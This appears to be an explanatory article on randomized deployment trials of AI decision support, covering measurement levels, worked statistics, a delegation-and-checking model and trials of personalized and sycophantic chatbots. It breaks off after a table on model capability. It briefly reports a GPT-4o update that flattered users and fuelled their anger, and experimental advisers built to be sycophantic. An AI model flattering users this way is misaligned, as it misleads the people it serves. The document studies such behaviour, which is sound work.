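# Randomized deployment trials of AI decision support

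## What a deployment trial measures that an accuracy test does not

A randomized deployment trial of AI decision support is an experiment on people who use an AI tool for advice in their ordinary work or life but make the final decision themselves. Researchers randomly assign which tool, or which version of it, each person gets, then measure what happens afterwards, such as whether patients recover or a customer's problem stays solved. The more common way to judge an AI model is an accuracy test, in which researchers give it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right.

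A hospital doctor who is not a heart specialist might order an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A model analyses the recording and puts a warning on the doctor's screen if the heart is probably pumping weakly. The doctor can then order an ultrasound scan, call a cardiologist or carry on as before. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine studies, describes a trial of such a warning with 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan.

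Customer-service agents on Taobao, a shopping site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, handle refunds and late deliveries by chat. An AI assistant drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agent can send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week experiment in early 2024 in which 2,895 of 5,940 agents had the assistant and the rest worked without it.

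The doctor and the agent are the decision-makers here, and the patient and the customer are the recipients, the people the decision affects. When someone asks a chatbot about their own symptoms, one person is both. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that this split makes advice unlike a drug, because the physician sees the alert and it can affect the patient's outcome only through the physician's behaviour.

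### From the answer to the result

A model's answer affects the recipient through several steps. The user reads the answer, interprets it, makes a decision and acts, and the action has a result. Any step can fail even when the previous one succeeds.

Users can fail to take in a model's advice even when it is good. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of medical scenarios on their own, but were of little help to members of the public, who identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases when using them. Users can also take in the advice and then judge it badly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on dermatology questions, unaware that the model's answer or its citations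 were wrong on some of them. Their overall accuracy rose, but they also became more likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

A changed decision may not change the care a patient receives. Clinicians in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) often revised their plans for written eye cases after seeing the AI's plan. But busy clinicians tend to write down only the next step, so seeing a comprehensive plan may just prompt them to write out what they already intended to do.

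The Taiwanese heart warning overcame all of these obstacles, and doctors newly diagnosed a weak heart in 1.5% of patients with the warning and 1.1% without it. With the warning, 34.2% of their ultrasound scans confirmed the condition, compared with 20.2% without it. Deaths within 30 days hardly differed, at 4.3% and 4.5%, but 30 days may be too short for treatment of a weak heart to save many lives. Taj and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias, partly because the investigators changed the definition of the main outcome, so even the rise in diagnoses deserves some caution. Warnings do sometimes reduce deaths. In another Taiwanese trial in the same review, where a model warned doctors of patients at high risk of dying, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% under usual care.

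### Four rungs of measurement

Researchers can take measurements at four main points along this chain: answer accuracy, rate of use, process measures and outcomes.

**Answer accuracy** is the share of the model's answers that are right when nobody is using them. A high score means that the model gives good advice, but not that anyone will take it or that taking it will help. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that a model can forecast outcomes accurately even though acting on its forecasts improves nothing, because the benefit depends on how people and institutions respond.

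**Rate of use** is how often people open the tool or follow its advice. Alibaba's agents used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats, and 17.9% of agents with access never used one. Low use can explain a lack of effect that might otherwise be blamed on the model. Heavy use does not rule out harm, because people may follow bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where the AI gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted them wholly or partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Light use is not always a bad sign either. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) note in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* that a clinician may reject advice because of the patient's wishes or information that the model lacks.

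A **process measure** records what people did, such as the notes they wrote, the tests they ordered, or the minutes they spent. A change in this measure means that the tool changed what people did. Whether that benefits the recipient depends on how strongly those actions affect the result, and the link can be very weak. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found a correlation of 0.008 between the time they saved with AI and the change in their output. The workers estimated their own output, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support the assumption that saved time leads to more output.

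An **outcome** is what happened to the recipient, the work or the user's welfare after the decision. People usually care about outcomes, but an outcome alone gives little clue to the reason for it. Wang and Baiocchi warn that a null result may mean only that the tool delivered its advice in an unhelpful way. Outcomes are also noisy. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between endpoints that researchers can clearly attribute to the AI and endpoints that matter more clinically, such as mortality, which many other things also affect. Random assignment keeps those other things from biasing the comparison, but they still add noise, so the trial needs more patients.

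The Alibaba experiment measured several outcomes and found improvements in only some of them. Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which averaged 38%, so there is no clear evidence that it helped agents solve more problems.

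Most of the medical evidence concerns accuracy, process or clinical actions rather than patients' health. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, three reported only technical accuracy, 13 reported process measures, four documented clinical actions and none measured patients' health, although two of them enrolled more than 25,000 people each. Among 26 studies of treatment decisions in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, four judged the AI by patients' outcomes. *From bedside to bench* calls impact studies of predictive AI "concerningly scarce", even for tools already in routine use. Jain and colleagues found no steady progression from better diagnosis to better health across ten studies in primary care. Only two of the ten were trials that assessed outcomes important to patients, and neither demonstrated a benefit. This is weak evidence that the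 tools fail to improve health, but it provides no evidence that they succeed. Because different studies tested different tools and measured different kinds of results, comparing them cannot show how one tool's accuracy affects patients' health.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose a group of clinics tries an AI adviser on 4,000 patients and counts treatment failures, meaning patients who are still ill after two weeks. For each patient a computer tosses a coin. On heads the clinician sees the AI's advice, on tails not. Each of these two conditions is an arm of the trial, and the one without AI is the comparison arm. The coin toss has no connection with how ill the patient is or how good the clinician is, so the arms differ at the start only by luck. These are the invented results:

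| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clinicians | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | −5 points |
| Experienced clinicians | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | +1 point |
| All | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 160 of 2,000 (8%) | −2 points |

The estimand is the quantity a trial is designed to estimate. Here it is the difference in the risk of failure at two weeks, among patients like these, between giving clinicians the advice and withholding it. Small changes to the wording of this definition produce a different quantity. Ni and colleagues estimated both the effect of *access* to the assistant (the 0.042 rating points above) and the effect of *using* it (0.184 points for a move from no use to use in every chat). They essentially divided the effect of access by the resulting rise in use to get the second figure. This is valid only if access has no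 effect on agents who never use the tool, and they found no significant effect among those agents. A manager deciding whether to install the assistant mostly needs the effect of access.

The −2 points in the table is an estimate, and another 4,000 patients would have given a somewhat different one. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: if researchers repeated the trial many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a difference between two proportions the standard error is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂). With 10% and 8% failing among 2,000 patients each, that comes to 0.9 points. The interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −3.8 to −0.2. So the AI probably helps, and the benefit could be substantial or close to nothing. (The formula treats patients as independent of one another. Patients who share a clinician are not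 quite that, and the honest interval would be wider.)

An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. The AI's effect is −5 points with new clinicians and +1 with experienced ones, so the interaction is 6 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 9.5. That interval is twice as wide as the one for the overall effect, even though both come from the same patients. The trial randomly assigned the AI but not clinician experience, and experienced clinicians may see sicker patients. The trial therefore establishes that the effect differs between the two groups, but not that experience is the reason.

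This pattern also occurs in real trials. In one described by Jain and colleagues, software prompted clinicians to offer drugs that prevent HIV infection. Overall, 6% of patients started such care with the prompts and 4.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A planned interaction test found a larger effect among clinicians who already looked after people with HIV.

### Tests that resemble a deployment trial

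A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, medical benchmarks provide a complete history assembled by experts, a fixed list of possible answers, and a score that counts all errors equally. In a clinic, patients give sparse histories that change as they talk, and missing a dangerous condition does far more harm than making a needless referral.

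Studies that use written case descriptions can include a human decision-maker, and some use random assignment. In one such trial, which Taj and colleagues include, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases with or without the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74% (confidence interval for the difference, −4 to 8 points). The trial had no patients, so it could not measure patient outcomes. Two studies from Kenya show the same difference between testing on written cases and testing in care. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate answers to 507 written cases. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in working clinics and found better notes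 but no significant change in treatment failure.

A before-and-after study takes place in ordinary use, but the difference it finds can also reflect anything else that changed after the tool arrived. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, a study of human auditors of mental health services, lists better documentation, evolving clinical practice, a different mix of cases and new instructions to auditors as other possible explanations for its findings. Deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fell by 1.9 percentage points in two American emergency departments after they introduced an AI alert for nurses. Taj and colleagues treat that figure only as an association because the study had no comparison group over the same period. In a randomized trial, the arms run at the same time, so a change in staffing or season affects both.

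The commercial A/B test comes closest to a deployment trial. A company randomly assigns users, often in enormous numbers, to different versions of a product in ordinary use. Alibaba's experiment was an A/B test, and it counts as a deployment trial because it followed customers to see whether their problems came back. A/B tests usually measure something else. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the primary indicators of a chatbot's success are the breadth and depth of users' engagement over one week. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) draws on 27 experiments with an assistant at Meta, and its main outcome is also engagement over seven days. Engagement is an ambiguous sign of whether an assistant helped, because people also return when the last answer did not work.

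OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a randomized trial that missed a harmful change in a model's behaviour. In April 2025 the company tested an update to GPT-4o on a small share of users, measuring thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. The results were good, and OpenAI launched the update although some expert testers felt that something was off. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began to withdraw it within days. The randomization had worked, but the trial did not measure users' welfare.

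### What a plain "AI or no AI" trial averages over

Four features of a deployment can change the effect of AI advice. Model behaviour covers how the AI acts in ways a trial can set, such as its error rate, its tone or how readily it answers "I don't know". Verification cost is the time, effort or money a user must spend to find out whether advice is right. User expertise includes skill at the task and checking skill, which is the ability to detect a wrong AI answer with a given amount of effort. Downstream loss is the harm from a wrong decision, whoever bears it.

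A trial that compares AI with no AI leaves all four as they are at the site, so its result is an average over the local mix. At Alibaba, the assistant lowered ratings for the fifth of agents with the best earlier ratings and caused more of their customers to return with the same problem, but the average did not show this. In the invented example, the 2-point benefit depends on half the patients seeing a new clinician. In a hospital where nine in ten see an experienced one, the same effects give 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 points, which is a slight harm.

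Researchers can at least break the average down by expertise afterwards, because both kinds of clinician took part. They cannot do that for a factor that never varied. If every clinician in the AI arm had the same model and the same slow way of checking it, researchers would have needed more trial arms to learn what a more cautious model or a quicker check would have done.

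## Why the four factors have to be studied together

The four factors need to be studied together, even though extra arms need extra patients, because there is good reason to expect them to interact. If they do, the results of separate trials, such as one of a more cautious model and another of a quicker way to check it, can't simply be added up. How carefully people check AI advice probably depends on how long checking takes, how good they are at it, how often they expect the AI to be wrong and what they lose by a mistake. When one of these changes, people may check more or less, and that alters how much the other three matter.

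Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) turn this idea into a small mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. The model is theoretical, and they chose the numbers in their main example to make its effects easy to see. But it is simple enough to work through by hand, and a trial could prove its predictions wrong.

### The model

A worker faces a task that comes out right or wrong. They can do it by hand or delegate it, which here means starting from the AI's answer and deciding how carefully to check it. If a check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker stays responsible for the result either way, so delegation still counts as decision support. An institution, such as a hospital, employs the worker and also gains or loses depending on the result.

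| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p_w | worker's chance of getting the task right by hand | 0.75 |
| p_a | AI's chance of getting it right | 0.65 |
| s | effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 to 1 | the worker chooses |
| α | checking skill | varies |
| φ(s) | chance that a check catches an AI error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
| C_v(s) | cost of checking | s |
| C_w | cost of doing the task by hand | 2 |
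| b_W, ℓ_W | worker's benefit from success, loss from failure | 8, 6 |
| b_I, ℓ_I | institution's benefit from success, loss from failure | 14, 12 |
| ξ | share of the worker's costs that falls on the institution | 0.3 |

This setup includes all four factors. Model behaviour enters through p_a and verification cost through C_v. Skill enters in two ways, since α is skill at checking and skill at the task lowers C_w. Downstream loss is divided into ℓ_W and ℓ_I according to who bears it.

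Let d be the probability that the worker delegates. The task can come out right because the worker does it by hand and succeeds, because the AI's answer is right, or because the AI's answer is wrong but the worker catches the error and then gets the task right. Adding these chances gives the probability of success:

P = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The worker's expected cost, if running the AI costs nothing, is

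C = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w]

and the two utilities, for worker and institution, are

U_W = b_W·P − ℓ_W·(1 − P) − C

U_I = b_I·P − ℓ_I·(1 − P) − ξ·C

The worker chooses d and s to maximize U_W, and the institution gets whatever U_I results. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, while the full burden of checking counts against U_W and only 30% of it counts against U_I. So a sensible worker may check less than the institution would like.

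### Why behaviour jumps

For any given checking effort, U_W is linear in d, so the best d is 1 if delegating is worth even slightly more to the worker than doing the task by hand, and 0 if it is worth slightly less. A tiny change in skill or cost can therefore switch a worker in the model between always delegating and never delegating.

Suppose a worker is so bad at checking that it isn't worth doing. Blind delegation saves the worker C_w, the effort of doing the task by hand, but lowers the chance of success by 0.10, a loss to the worker of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. If C_w is 1.3, the worker does the task by hand. If C_w is 1.5, the worker delegates blindly, and the institution's utility drops from about 7.1 to 4.9.

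A worker can also switch abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating it with checks. When the task costs 1, this happens at a checking skill of about 0.35, where checking effort jumps from zero to 0.75. The small increase in skill that triggers the switch lowers the institution's payoff slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0, because the checks still miss about two thirds of the AI's errors. When the task costs 2, however, even weak checkers delegate, and checking effort rises smoothly from zero once skill passes 0.17.

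Huang and colleagues test how much these results depend on their simplifications. Adding a small penalty for heavy delegation makes some workers delegate part of the time, and mixing easy and hard tasks blurs the boundaries between the three ways of working. Under both changes, some workers still gain and others still lose. A real trial averages over many people and tasks, so its results will probably change gradually where the model predicts an abrupt change.

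### One worked example

Suppose the task takes 2 units of effort by hand. Doing it by hand gives the worker 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2 = 2.5 and the institution 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9. Blind delegation takes no effort but gets only 65% of tasks right, which gives the worker 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 and the institution 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9. The worker gains by delegating blindly and the institution loses.

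Checking changes the worker's utility by 0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2) × φ(s) − s = 2.975·φ(s) − s. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best effort, s = (√(5.95α) − 1)/(2α), or zero if that is negative. A strong checker (skill α = 2) chooses an effort of about 0.61, which catches 71% of the AI's errors. The chance of success becomes 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.71 × 0.75 = 0.836, with a disutility of 0.61 + 0.35 × 0.71 × 2 = 1.11. For a weak checker (α = 0.1) the formula is negative, so they do not check.

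| What the worker does | Tasks right | Worker's utility | Institution's utility, failure costs 12 | Institution's utility, failure costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| Delegates blindly (skill 0.1) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 | −4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (skill 2) | 84% | 4.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 |

Without AI, both workers do the task by hand. With AI, the institution gains about 2.5 from the strong checker and loses 2.0 from the weak one. A two-arm trial with equal numbers of both would show an average gain of about 0.3, and a reader would conclude that the tool does very little. If the trial counted only correct results, it would show a small harm, because success rises by 8.6 points among strong checkers and falls by 10 among weak ones. The institution still gains slightly on average because its workers save effort.

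These averages are sensitive to the skill assumed for strong checkers. The paper's charts stop at a skill of 1, and with strong checkers at that level, the institution's gain from them is 1.7 and the trial's average is slightly negative, at −0.2. Workers with a skill of 1 also spend more effort on checking (0.72) than workers with a skill of 2 but catch fewer errors, so minutes spent checking would be a poor process measure of how well people check.

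If the institution's loss from a failure, ℓ_I, rises from 12 to 40 and nothing else changes, both workers act exactly as before, because ℓ_I does not appear in the worker's utility. But the same behaviour now has much larger consequences, with a gain of 4.9 from the strong checker and a loss of 4.8 from the weak one, which average to a gain of less than 0.1. A trial that measured only how often people checked or followed the advice would show no difference between the low-loss and high-loss settings.

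The result is different if the loss falls on the worker. When ℓ_W rises from 6 to 14 and the institution's loss returns to 12, the weak checker no longer gains from blind delegation and goes back to doing the task by hand. The tool's effect there is therefore zero instead of −2.0. Calling an arm "high stakes" is thus too vague, because the person who bears the loss may not be the person who decides how hard to check.

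### A market where customers can leave

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a case where the checker does lose money when an error harms someone else. Companies resell AI models' answers to users. A reseller can pay to check each answer, but the user cannot see whether it has. The chance of a hallucination, here a false answer, is h₀·exp(−βe), where h₀ is the AI model's own error rate, e is the checking effort and β is how well checking works. A user who gets a false answer leaves for good, so the reseller checks to keep that user's future payments, and does no checking if those payments are worth nothing to it.

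When more users have a lot to lose, the reseller checks more and charges more. Everyone gets the same contract, so users with little at stake also get and pay for checking that exists mainly because of other customers. In a numerical example, when high-stakes users are less than about a quarter of the market, resellers choose a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time and make up for its errors with checking. Above that share, resellers pay six times the fee for a model that is wrong 13% of the time.

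This theory is also untested, but it points to a limit of trials. A month-long trial with a fixed supplier holds the model and the supplier's checking constant, whereas in a market both could change in response to who is buying.

### Predictions that a trial could refute

The following predictions come from putting other numbers into the two models. Each figure is a change in the institution's utility. Strong and weak checkers are defined as before, and the task cost is 2 unless stated otherwise. The signs and relative sizes of the figures matter more than their exact values, which depend on the invented parameters.

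1. A better AI model can harm weak checkers who would otherwise do the task by hand. If the task costs 1 and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, strong checkers gain 0.5, but weak checkers switch to blind delegation and lose 1.0. If the task costs 2, weak checkers were delegating blindly anyway, and they gain 1.3. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an older model with a similar result, where workers stop looking for information because the AI usually decides, and an organisation may then prefer to hold back on making the AI more reliable. Similar gains from a better model among strong and weak checkers, at every level of task skill, would count against this prediction.

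2. A modest cut in verification cost does nothing for weak checkers, but a larger one does. If checking becomes 30% cheaper, strong checkers gain 0.3 and weak checkers still do not check. If it becomes 50% cheaper, the gains are 0.6 and 0.5. A trial could refute this by finding that weak checkers respond to small cuts as readily as strong ones. It would have to measure checking skill beforehand, since in this example halving the cost of effort has exactly the same effect as doubling the skill.

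3. A larger loss to the institution or the recipient leaves checking unchanged and widens the gap between strong and weak checkers. In the example the gap grows from 4.5 to 9.7. The prediction fails if people check more when only somebody else stands to lose, as conscientious doctors may well do.

4. A larger loss to the decision-maker leads to more checking or less delegation. Experiments with money at stake give this mixed support. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), stakes raised the share of correct answers but did not significantly increase people's willingness to withhold one.

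5. Checking skill predicts who benefits, even among people equally good at the task. If it does not, the model is wrong about its central variable.

6. Suppliers check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, and do not check at all when they expect no further business. Testing this means randomizing whole markets or customer groups, which would be hard to arrange.

The first five are claims about interactions or depend on comparing subgroups, so testing them takes far more people than testing an average effect.

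### Do people behave like the worker in the model?

Three of the model's assumptions about the worker are not quite true of real users: that the worker weighs benefits and drawbacks correctly, knows how often the AI is wrong, and is as good at redoing a task the AI got wrong as at any other task.

The best test of rationality comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, and randomly varied whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. Five specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but on average this did not make them more accurate. Seeing the predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was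 confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure.

A rational user with correct beliefs could not do worse with extra information unless they were saving effort. These radiologists were not saving effort, since they spent about 4% longer on a case with the AI, and cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors of judgement. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where the ideal is 1 for each. They also treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray, and so counted some of the evidence twice.

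Harm can therefore arise in a way that the model leaves out, and easier checking might do little about it. The experiment fits the model in one respect. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which experience and unassisted accuracy did not reliably predict who gained from the AI, but a realistic view of one's own accuracy did. Such self-knowledge is not the same as checking skill, but the finding suggests that skill at the task is the wrong variable to rely on.

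Huang and colleagues use the same radiology data to show how to estimate their parameters, but the exercise is rather strained. One clinician read 44.7% of 38 cases completely correctly alone and 39.5% with the AI, which scored 36.8% by itself. The clinician took longer with the AI, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of the time spent on data entry to obtain a saving. They also dropped cases where the clinician had overruled a correct AI answer, because their model assumes that checking never leads a clinician to reject a correct answer. The fitted model then implies that this clinician should have ignored the AI. They present this as an illustration, and it should not count as evidence for the model.

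Users' beliefs about AI are also unreliable. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 2% of respondents thought generative AI never makes mistakes and 18% thought it rarely does. Users and non-users gave similar answers, so experience may not correct these beliefs. Small misjudgements matter in the model. If a weak checker whose task costs 1 believes the AI is right 70% of the time when the truth is 65%, they delegate blindly and lower the institution's utility from 7.2 to 4.9.

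People also expect AI to save more time and effort than it does, according to three experiments with 2,691 participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026). Using the AI made participants' estimates of the time saved less accurate, and they then used it more often. A trial could separate wrong beliefs from sensible reluctance to check by varying what users learn about the tool's error rate and time savings.

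The assumption of independent errors may matter most. The formula for P assumes that a worker who catches an AI error then succeeds with the usual probability p_w, but cases that the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items, such as factual questions and possibly unsafe plans by an AI, and took the most common answer of three people on each. Without help, people were right on 62.5% of all items but only 36.7% of those that the model Sonnet got wrong. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for both people and AI, so the figures will not carry over directly to a clinic.

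Still, the same proportional drop in the worked example would lower the worker's success rate on tasks that the AI got wrong from 75% to 44%. The institution's gain from the strong checker would then shrink from 2.5 to about 0.1, even after the worker adjusted their effort. The institution would still lose 2.0 with the weak checker, so the tool would be clearly harmful on average.

Seeing the AI's answer may make people more likely to err where the AI does. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealized case in which neither side sees the other's output, and decision support breaks that condition. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% unaided. They did not treat this comparison as causal. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across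 Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calculates how much ignoring this overlap increases a user's expected loss. In its model, the user combines prior knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's evidence, with a total precision of T, but wrongly treats their own evidence and the AI's as independent. Their expected loss is 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where τ_A is the precision of the AI's evidence and λ measures how far it overlaps with the user's. The second term is zero when there is no overlap, but with enough overlap a user can do worse with a fairly accurate AI than without one, even if they check as hard as they can.

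## Model behaviour: what can be varied between arms

Huang and colleagues reduce the AI's behaviour to one number, the chance that its answer is right. But equally accurate assistants can differ in other ways that may change what a user does, such as how readily they agree with the user or how often they decline to answer. Researchers can randomize any such difference, but they rarely manage to change one behaviour without changing others.

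| Behaviour | What differs between arms | How researchers can set it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well the AI does the task alone | Give each arm a different model | Tone, length, speed |
| Errors | How often the AI is wrong, and on which cases | Plant wrong answers, or instruct the model to argue for them | How coherent the advice is |
| Agreement | How far the AI sides with the user | Change the model's instructions, or edit its replies | Which actions the AI suggests |
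| Personalization | Which facts about the user the AI receives | Add survey answers or past chats to the instructions | Length, familiarity of tone |
| Abstention | When the AI withholds an answer | Hide answers below a confidence threshold | Accuracy of the answers that remain |

Most of the instructions are in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message. Changing the prompt is easy and leaves the underlying model the same, but the model may fail to follow an instruction or apply it too strongly. Planted answers, which researchers write in advance, give exact control over the error rate but cannot respond to what the user says. With filtering, software blocks or rewrites some of the model's replies before the user sees them.

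### Did the arms really differ?

A manipulation check measures whether the arms differed in the behaviour that the researchers meant to change. Without one, a null result may mean either that the behaviour does not matter or that it barely changed. A thorough check also measures unintended differences between the arms.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built three advisers from one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the system prompt, they told the sycophantic (overly agreeable) adviser to support the user's views. Because language models lean towards agreement by default, they passed the neutral adviser's replies through a second model call that removed any validating language. For the challenging adviser, they added a hidden exchange in which a user asks for flaws in their reasoning. They tested the advisers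 before the study, had a language model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how validating or challenging their adviser had been.

The advisers behaved as intended, but the sycophantic one also gave more self-focused suggestions, with less regard for other people. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more agreement from the effect of different advice.

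Instructions to a model can have side effects even when it has no information to apply them to. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier chats in the memory arm, a summary of the user's answers to a long survey in another arm, and neither in the control arm. On the first day there were no earlier chats to summarize, yet participants in the memory arm were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than those in the control arm, by 0.35 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the instructions on how to personalize may explain this. Giving the control arm the same instructions, without any personal details, would have separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the personalization.

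The manipulation check made the null results more informative. Participants rated both personalized chatbots as clearly more personal than the control, so they had noticed the difference. Yet after five days they felt no closer to the personalized chatbots than to the control, and in a test of over-reliance they accepted no more impossible suggestions from them. The experiment measured attitudes and willingness to take advice, so it tested effects only as far as rate of use.

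### A trial of personal advice in Britain

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied three model behaviours at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran it in July 2025 with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% of them answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

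The trial randomized three features of the model's instructions: whether they stressed safe practice, whether they asked for specific or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The eight combinations make this a 2×2×2 factorial trial. A ninth group, the control arm, talked to the same model about hobbies. Every participant in the eight advice arms contributes to the estimate for every factor. For example, the effect of personalization is estimated by comparing about 1,000 people who had it with about 1,000 who didn't.

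At the second survey, 75.6% of people in the advice arms said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control arm, where the chatbot also made suggestions. Personalization raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two factors had no detectable effect. No interaction between factors was detected either, but this is weak evidence that there were none. About 1,950 people from the advice arms answered the second survey, so the margin of error is roughly ±4 percentage points for the effect of one factor and ±8 for an interaction between two. An interaction twice the size of the personalization effect would have had about an even chance of being detected.

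The manipulation checks make the result for the safety prompt harder to interpret. The prompt cut the share of the chatbot's messages that contained advice by about 4 percentage points. It did not detectably reduce harmful advice, which was already rare, at 0.09% of messages. In every arm, a filter also replaced any message it flagged as harmful before the participant saw it. In effect, the safety arms received slightly less advice, so the trial provides little evidence about what safer advice would do. The prompt for specific advice raised the share of messages containing advice by only 2 points, so that contrast may have been too weak to matter.

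The researchers combined ten questionnaires on matters such as mood, sleep and social life into a single well-being score. Straight after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies (interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the second survey the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Personalized advice left people slightly better off than advice without personal details, but no better off than the hobby chat did. In every arm, roughly 6–8% of people had a depression or anxiety score that rose past a clinical threshold.

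People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes, or eager to report them, also report feeling better.

This trial measured both rate of use and an outcome, well-being. Most participants reported acting on the advice, but they had no lasting gain in well-being over the control arm. However, one 20-minute chat is a small dose for such a broad measure. The control arm also used AI, so the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. The researchers arranged the chats, so this was not quite ordinary use, although the participants' problems and any actions they took were real.

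### Thirteen models of different capability

Capability is the behaviour that developers work hardest to improve, and two experiments have tested how much of the improvement carries over to users' work. In the first, Merali (2024, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI. A tenfold increase in training compute made translators 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. The time saving was 21.1% for translators who had been slow on an unaided first task and 4.9% for those who had been fast. Part of this gap is expected, since slow workers have more time to save.

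The second experiment, in another paper with the same main title (Merali, 2025), assigned each of over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a report on a company's expansion and analysing a test of two versions of a product. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if an experienced professional gave it at least 5 out of 7. Having a model raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. People finished about 8% faster for each year newer their model was.

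The quality of their work did not improve with better models. Merali compared people and models on the tasks that needed only analysis and writing:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to just over 6 |
| People with AI, whether weak or strong | about 4.35 |

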